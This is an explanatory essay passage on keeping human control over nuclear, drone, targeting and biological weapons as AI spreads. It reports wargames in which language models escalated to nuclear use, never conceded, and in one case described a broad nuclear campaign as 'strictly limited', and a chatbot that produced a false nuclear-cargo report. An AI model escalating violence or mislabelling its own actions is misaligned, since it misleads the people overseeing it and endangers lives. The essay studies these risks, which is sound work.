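Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. The last column covers only three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear choice to the maximum. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats a headline figure that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but this does not mean that they usually chose to destroy each other's countries.

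GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, facing defeat, ordered a broad nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited". Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves. The result is still uncomfortable, because a leader who receives a missile warning also faces a deadline.

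No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford, had noticed something similar in her own tests. Futurism quotes her as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

These experiments do not show that AI is about to start a nuclear war. The models had no access to weapons, and a choice that loses points in a game may not predict what the same model would do with real missiles, or with instructions written by a cautious general. Payne's prompts gave the models aggressive rivals and assigned them national leaders to imitate. No people played the same games, so he compares the models with the historical record, in which leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. He does cite a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth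 and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

According to AI Frontiers' commentary, the fixation on AI launching the missiles distracts from more realistic threats. Simulations can still help a government decide whether to let a model *advise* a leader, because a model's advice, like its moves in a simulation, consists of words. Simulations are also covering more topics. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control as well as escalation.

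### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar statement together that year for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Britain separately promised to maintain human political control of its weapons at all times. In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear order.

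The agreement between Biden and Xi is narrower, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. That goes further than the text, since a president could rely on an AI system's advice and still make the decision himself. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former White House arms control director Pranay Vaddi, treats the agreement as only a starting point. Chatham House suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state, or asking leaders to make their own declarations.

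In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which asks nuclear-armed states to declare that their command systems will stay under human control. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the small number that voted against. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and voting against this one did not cancel the promises the United States had already made. The vote suggests that governments are more willing to make such promises in their own words than to accept other countries' wording.

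None of these texts says how anyone would check compliance. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or what states mean by "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and notes that it lacks agreed definitions and any means of holding states to account. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told *Politico* that there appeared to be no standing guidance inside the Pentagon on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command.

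### How early warning could leave only nominal control

A government could keep all of these promises and still lose much of the control they are meant to protect. The president would decide, officers would check the codes, and crews would turn the keys, but none of them could assess the warning they were acting on.

The United States is replacing many parts of its nuclear command and communications network, which by some estimates includes 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). This creates an opportunity to add AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will enter such networks over the next decade and play a larger part in supporting decisions. There are good reasons to want this, since software that sorted satellite and radar data faster could catch errors and give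 a president more minutes to think.

AI could also make officers more likely to believe the false alarms that remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that the warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand is then genuine, and officers learn to distrust them. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold, to one day in 100,000. Ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, but officers might serve for decades without seeing any, and their experience would give them no reason to doubt an alarm when it came.

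If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack that day to one in a thousand, about 99 per cent of the improved system's alarms would be genuine, provided that the system worked as well as in peacetime. Nobody could be sure that it would, because an enemy would be moving forces in unfamiliar ways and perhaps trying to deceive the sensors, giving the system data unlike any it had handled before.

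The Future of Life Institute's *AI and nuclear problem analysis and policy recommendations* argues that people are unlikely to contradict an AI system that reports a nuclear launch, whether or not it is right, and that they can't easily find out how the most advanced systems reach their conclusions. Operators have already trusted simpler machines that were wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

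Officers have also caught false warnings. In November 1979 a computer at the North American air-defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet attack after someone loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found no missiles, and stood down. Like Petrov, they could compare the warning with a source that did not share its error. If an AI system merged the data from every sensor into one assessment and officers saw only the result, they could not make that comparison, even if humans still made every decision.

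A pledge that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons permits such a system. The American, British and French pledge to keep humans involved in *informing* the decision might rule it out, but only if "involved" means that officers can see the separate sensor readings and have time to question them. War on the Rocks, a defence website, published a similar warning that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

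Governments can give leaders more time to decide without improving any software. American, British and French missile submarines at sea would very probably survive a surprise attack, so a president or prime minister could wait to see whether warheads landed and still retaliate. The pressure to decide within minutes comes mainly from the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A leader who gave up that option would have much less need to trust a warning from a machine.

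## Checking drones and targeting systems

Armies use software for more tasks in conventional war than in nuclear war. Drones in Ukraine can steer themselves through the last part of an attack, and American planners used software to prepare target lists for the war with Iran. None of this software is close to superintelligent.

### The jobs that software now does

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. Its pilot sits several kilometres away, watches its camera feed through goggles, and flies it into the target. The weak point is the radio link, which both armies jam. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this kind failed to reach their targets.

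Jamming explains much of the automation in drones. Near the end of its flight, a drone drops low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and it may be close to an enemy jammer. If the final approach is automated, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone tracks that part of the picture and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost. In 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 kits that do this. A person still chooses the target, but if the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off when a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the vehicle.

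Navigation is also partly automatic. When jammers block satellite positioning, software can locate a drone by comparing the ground below with stored images. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones could then do a job that had taken eight or nine. These figures come from wartime Ukraine, not a controlled trial.

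Recognising a target without a person's help is hard. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. The same article reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could identify a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer models may well do better.

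Some forces may already let drones pick their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, searches for and selects targets by itself. This claim comes from one side in a war and is hard to check. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a powerful computer, but not whether a person approved its last attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often leaves unclear how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

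Coordination between drones is the newest of these jobs. In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer. A person chooses the target area, a reconnaissance drone scouts the route, and two bomber drones coordinate when each will strike. The units usually flew three drones together and sometimes as many as eight.

### How many people a drone still needs

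Reliable figures for the number of operators per drone are scarce and vary greatly. The American Predator, a large drone of an earlier generation, needed about 168 people to keep one aircraft on patrol around the clock, by the air force's count. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each had its own pilot. The Swarmer crews in the *Journal*'s account needed three people to operate three drones on a mission that would otherwise have taken nine people.

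Reported ratios are much higher in demonstrations. In a 2021 American military exercise, one person supervised more than a hundred unarmed drones and ground robots, and researchers at Oregon State University found that the workload was usually manageable. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test and claimed that one soldier controlled over 200 drones in it. No enemy was jamming or shooting at either swarm, so one person could be limited to far fewer drones in combat.

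Drone operations also involve people other than pilots. Software does little to assemble, transport, arm or repair drones, and a commander still decides what the mission is. A drone that flies itself may still need a dozen people on the ground, because no army yet has many robots that could do their work.

Not all of those people restrain the weapon, however. Ukraine hid its 117 drones in wooden cabins and brought them close to the Russian bases on lorries. According to Russian news reports, the drivers thought they were delivering ordinary cargo. The attack could not have happened without them, but they had no chance to refuse because they did not know about it. Factory workers are in a similar position because they usually know that they are making weapons but not where an army will use them. By the time they find out, thousands of the weapons may already be in storage.

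One person in the right place could block the missile strike described earlier, but a drone pilot who refuses grounds only one drone or one group of drones. A ruler who wants to use drones against his own people therefore needs only enough willing people to operate the number of drones he has in mind.

Suppose a ruler wants 100,000 drones over his cities, and only one soldier in twenty would use them against civilians. If every drone needs its own pilot, he has to search through two million soldiers to find enough pilots. That is about as many as serve in the Chinese armed forces, the largest in the world. If one person can direct a hundred drones, he needs only a thousand willing operators and could find them among 20,000 soldiers. These figures are invented, and they leave out the ground crews, who would number in the thousands and could stall the operation. But they show why the number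 of drones per operator matters so much to Amodei's argument about drone armies. A ruler who needs fewer operators can more easily staff the force entirely with loyalists.

### The military case for autonomy

Armies have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. The most pressing in Ukraine is jamming, since a drone that can finish its attack without a signal is worth several that can't. Both armies there also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, through which the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable limits range and can snag or break, so it doesn't replace autonomy everywhere.

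Speed matters most in defence, so a base under attack by dozens of drones has the same reason to automate its guns as a ship with a Phalanx. These weapons are the easiest to justify because they shoot at machines, and a mistaken shot at a drone only wastes ammunition. However, it would be a catastrophe if one shot at an airliner by mistake.

Autonomy can also save the lives of an army's own soldiers. Drone pilots are valuable targets, and automating part of their work means that fewer pilots are needed and that they can work further from the enemy. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want machines to do dangerous jobs, because it is short of soldiers and faces a larger enemy.

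The argument from precision is less settled. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified its target. That is a plausible goal, but evidence that drones now hit their targets more often doesn't show that they choose targets better, since a missile can hit a school by striking exactly the coordinates that planners gave it.

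Jamming and speed justify automating the last minutes or seconds of an attack, but not reducing the number of officers who must approve the mission beforehand. Saving manpower is harder to reconcile with the worry about concentration of power, because an army that needs fewer soldiers also has fewer people who could refuse orders. A general may want a smaller army purely to save lives, but a future ruler would still inherit it.

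Amodei argues that democracies may need autonomous weapons to defend themselves. His argument is strong when the threat is a foreign army, but a more powerful force is also more dangerous to citizens if their own leader turns it on them.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions from an operator. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

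Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban any type of weapon. "Appropriate" judgement may mean choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target in advance, then letting the weapon search. The directive also does not limit how many weapons one commander may direct, so a drone army with a single person in charge could comply if it worked as intended and was used lawfully.

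The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon cited it by date. The Pentagon would have had to notify Congress of any later revision within 30 days, but not the public. The agreement bars the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack, this restriction may rule out less than it seems to.

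A more visible change came in January 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy. In it, he called for AI tools for the department's three million staff and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI companies.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon during negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone, and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights. The Pentagon held that a private company should not be able to constrain military action.

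Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand in February 2026. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage by an adversary. No American company had publicly received it before. The designation shut Anthropic out of military contracts, and the company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March, noting that if the Pentagon was worried, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation against a critic. The Justice Department had told her that the dispute was about contract terms and that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems mid-operation, according to The Daily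 Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed.

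On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so far that it could apply to any government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing seemed likely. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other parts of the government can keep using it.

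The case matters for human control because a developer who trains a model to refuse certain orders creates a check that might remain after the model replaces soldiers. The appeals court has allowed the Pentagon to treat the ability to build in such refusals as a reason to exclude the developer. If the ruling stands, companies that want military business will have less reason to build them in.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument. If an officer refuses an order, a court martial can decide whether the order was lawful, but a model's refusal comes from a decision made by an unelected company, perhaps years earlier and without knowledge of the situation. An army that depended on such a model in battle would have to trust both the company's motives and its ability to foresee such situations.

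Anthropic's limits also allowed a great deal of military work. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. Neither use makes a weapon fully autonomous, because officers still approve the attacks.

### How targeting software can leave only nominal control

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make human control nominal even when the rules stay the same, because the officer can still say no but sees no reason to.

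On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated, but in October officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows about the findings from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News and whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

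The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military, and planners loaded the site into Maven with their other potential targets.

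In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing such target lists. Maven did much of that work in minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

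In American practice, a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Involving so many people offers little protection if they all rely on the same database entry and each assumes that someone or something else has checked it. A separate team for preventing civilian harm might have looked at the site afresh. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school, although the officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake.

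Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said humans kept the final decision on what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the public reporting contradicts him, and no one has shown that AI chose the school by itself. Former military officials blamed people for feeding Maven outdated data.

People made the same kind of mistake without AI in 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. So it would be wrong to call Minab an AI error, though the software mattered because it let planners prepare so many targets so fast and because some of them trusted it to do a check it was not meant to do. Software can also help with that check. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function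 to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

A second case from the same war began with a chatbot's mistake. In CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that an intelligence report in the spring described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the fullest retelling, The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, a Special Operations Command analyst had given a chatbot details from the ship's manifest along with secret intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Troops were preparing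 to board, with aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report.

CNN based the story on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Other outlets have repeated the story without adding independent evidence. It deserves less weight than Minab, where the strike and the deaths are beyond doubt. If the story is accurate, a human check worked, but only just. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to spot, since a chatbot's guess now looked like any other intelligence report.

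Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that CNN's sources also said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. An experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024 gives some support to the idea that experience matters. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust it, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

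Time pressure makes even experts less likely to review targets carefully. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers in Gaza had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined every target independently. If the officer's account is right, being in the loop gave him almost no control over the strikes.

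An army could test the officers who review targets by adding false ones to the list during exercises and counting how many they reject. If the officers approve nearly all of the false targets, their approval is nominal, even if it meets the regulations.

### The UN talks

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to spare civilians, whatever weapons it uses. Governments have spent 13 years discussing whether to add rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

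The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

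About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single objection can block one. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's position is striking because few countries have more to gain from autonomous drones. The same report also describes Russia drawing out the negotiations.

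Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the countries that object. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Such a treaty could set a standard but would not bind the major military powers that stayed out.

Even a binding treaty might do little about the concentration of power. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot control, and to restrict the rest. Merely requiring human judgement would not help, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would if it stopped armies from building them, because a ruler could not then turn them on a crowd.

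The convention also covers wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A ruler who sent armed drones against protesters could therefore be outside its scope, although human rights law would still prohibit unlawful killings. Negotiators could give a new protocol a wider scope, but every participating government would have to agree.

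## Checking biological and chemical weapons

A missile crew or a drone pilot can refuse to carry out an attack. With biological and chemical weapons, there are fewer chances to refuse at that stage, because most of the skilled work happens earlier, in laboratories and factories, and someone with little training might be able to release the finished weapon. The people who make these weapons are therefore best placed to prevent their use.

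### Why past programmes needed so many people

Much of the skill in this work is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to say how she knows. A beginner who follows the same written instructions as she does can fail for weeks and never find out why.

Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the success of past weapons programmes depended on how they organised and managed people as well as on money and equipment. Her cases are the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult (Adalja, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, 2015). Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised knowledge matters more than it does for most weapons. According to a summary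 by the bookseller Abbey's, she found that the projects were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

Each stage of the work needed different specialists, and skill at one stage did not carry over to the next. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, although many were builders, guards and other support staff. Secrecy made the problem worse, because specialists who were forbidden to talk to each other could not share what they learned. The knowledge can also fade. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a study of the Soviet programme and a weapons plant in Kazakhstan, examines how quickly former weapons scientists lose their skill. If they lose it quickly, a government that closes a programme may be unable to restart it from the files alone.

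These large staffs were a weak check on the Soviet leadership. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Enough scientists cooperated to keep it going, but in 1989 one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and revealed the programme's scale. A programme with a handful of staff would have had fewer potential defectors.

Chemical weapons depend on people somewhat differently from biological weapons. Chemicals behave more predictably than organisms, but they do not multiply, so an army using them widely needs large quantities, a plant to make them, and pilots or gunners to deliver them. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though it had money and trained scientists, but its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Most research on AI and laboratory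 skill concerns biology, so conclusions about chemical weapons are less certain.

### Advising, multiplying and replacing people

AI could reduce the need for skilled people in three ways. It could advise a novice, who then does work that once took training. It could make experts more productive, so that two do the work of ten. Or it could replace skilled people by directing automated equipment with none of them present. Only replacement would end human dependence in the laboratory, because in the other two cases somebody still has to do the work and can refuse.

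Needing fewer people can make a secret weapons project much more likely to go ahead undetected. Suppose a ruler's project needs ten specialists, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to take part or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 11 per cent. If AI lets two specialists do all the work, the chance that both cooperate is 64 per cent. These figures are invented, and a ruler would pick people he trusted, but two such people are easier to find than ten.

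AI advice mainly widens the choice of people who could do a project's work, rather than reducing the number of people it needs. A specialist's refusal matters less if the project can hire an amateur instead.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) argues that superintelligence is a lesser worry than people using "savant" software, which far exceeds humans in only one or a few fields. Sotos expects these people to become dangerous sooner. In his example, 3,000 biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of surviving for 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists, that falls to 23 years. Adding one superintelligence with the same odds to the original 3,000 biologists shortens the 231 years by only 28 days.

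The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are guesses. Large programmes have had disappointing results, which gives reason to doubt that thousands of individuals could each do this alone. The superintelligence looks unimportant mainly because Sotos first gives it the same odds as a biologist. He then considers one with a 5 per cent chance each year, which, added to the 3,000 biologists, would cut the 231 years to about 13. He argues that such a machine is no worse than 50,000 more people with the same knowledge, and that those people are a more likely and more immediate danger. This argument does not assume that the machine is harmless.

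### Testing novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI advice helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They randomly gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

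The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) achieved. Chance easily explains this difference. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

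Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, which a count of finishers doesn't measure.

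Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. Between the second week and the eighth, the group with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

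The trial gives little guidance about newer models, for several reasons:

- It was too small for what it found. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
- The models are out of date. GPT-5 arrived partway through the trial, and several generations have followed it. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the models of 2026.
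- Participants had four hours of training in using AI. A determined group could practise for months, or use software built for biology.

In other ways, the trial could overstate the danger. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to obtain materials, set up a workplace or join the tasks into one continuous project. A novice who passed every task would still have been far from able to make a weapon. The trial does not prove that AI advice is harmless, and the 1.4 does not measure how much more likely an attack has become.

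Experts still disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a significant barrier for non-experts but cites an analysis that calls the barrier overstated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI can supply some tacit knowledge and help people solve problems as they happen, over video and audio. However, according to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

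Hong and colleagues' results partly support both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. At least some of this skill is evidently easier to learn than they had thought. But very few people in either group could complete every task, and a real project needs all of its steps to work.

### Helping people who are already skilled

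AI may help experts more than novices, because an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the gain could be large for experts in neighbouring fields, who have good laboratory habits and lack only some of the knowledge.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested whether AI systems can write the code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure, which could save such a person from learning to do it. Nine biologists with programming experience, given up to five hours for the same task, scored an average of 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1 in all ten of their attempts.

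The researchers then tried the procedure on a real robot with an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and a harmless commercial kit. It worked all three times. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, sent it photographs, loaded its code and passed back the error messages. The assistant did not have to fix the code, but the kit came with instructions and someone had to lay everything out correctly.

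A model's refusal could replace some of the restraint that a specialist once provided. In September 2026, Anthropic said its systems had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the same research might also have led to better vaccines, and routine steps reveal even less about their purpose. In Liu and colleagues' robot task, only GPT-5.4 ever refused. A human colleague who saw the whole project would have more evidence of its purpose than a model asked about one step.

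### Laboratories that AI directs

In a *cloud laboratory*, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory in Boston and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots made them. GPT-5 then interpreted the measurements and proposed the next batch.

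After six rounds in six months, the cost was $422 a gram, about 40 per cent below the previous best of $698. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 without explaining the difference. On either count, GPT-5 had taken over a great deal of planning and analysis that scientists would normally do.

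People still did a lot of the physical work, and some of it took judgement. Staff prepared ingredients, loaded them and cleared them away. When the robots dispensed some liquids unreliably, staff changed the solutions and tested them by hand. They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and partway through they improved two of the main components themselves. They also retested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, the format that produced the record price. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needs "experienced operators" and that it has shown the result for only one protein.

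Other projects divide the work similarly. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) presents an AI agent that turns a scientist's plain-language request into instructions for an automated laboratory and monitors the run, while the scientist checks and corrects the plan. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025), agents ran robotic research instruments and stored what people taught them, so they needed less help the next time. According to that paper, full automation would still require further safeguards.

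*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the chores that remain in automated laboratories, such as restocking supplies, removing waste, calibrating machines and moving samples. A fault that a person would fix without thinking may stop the whole run. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match skills that rely on sight, touch and even smell. These are opinions about current tools, and better robots could prove them wrong, but the opinions are consistent with what happened in Boston.

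None of these projects replaced skilled people altogether. Automation is even further from replacing them outside a few expensive laboratories, because a robot that handles one kind of plate well may need reprogramming for a different kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) regards humans as still essential, but warns that partial automation could spread abilities that only specialists used to have.

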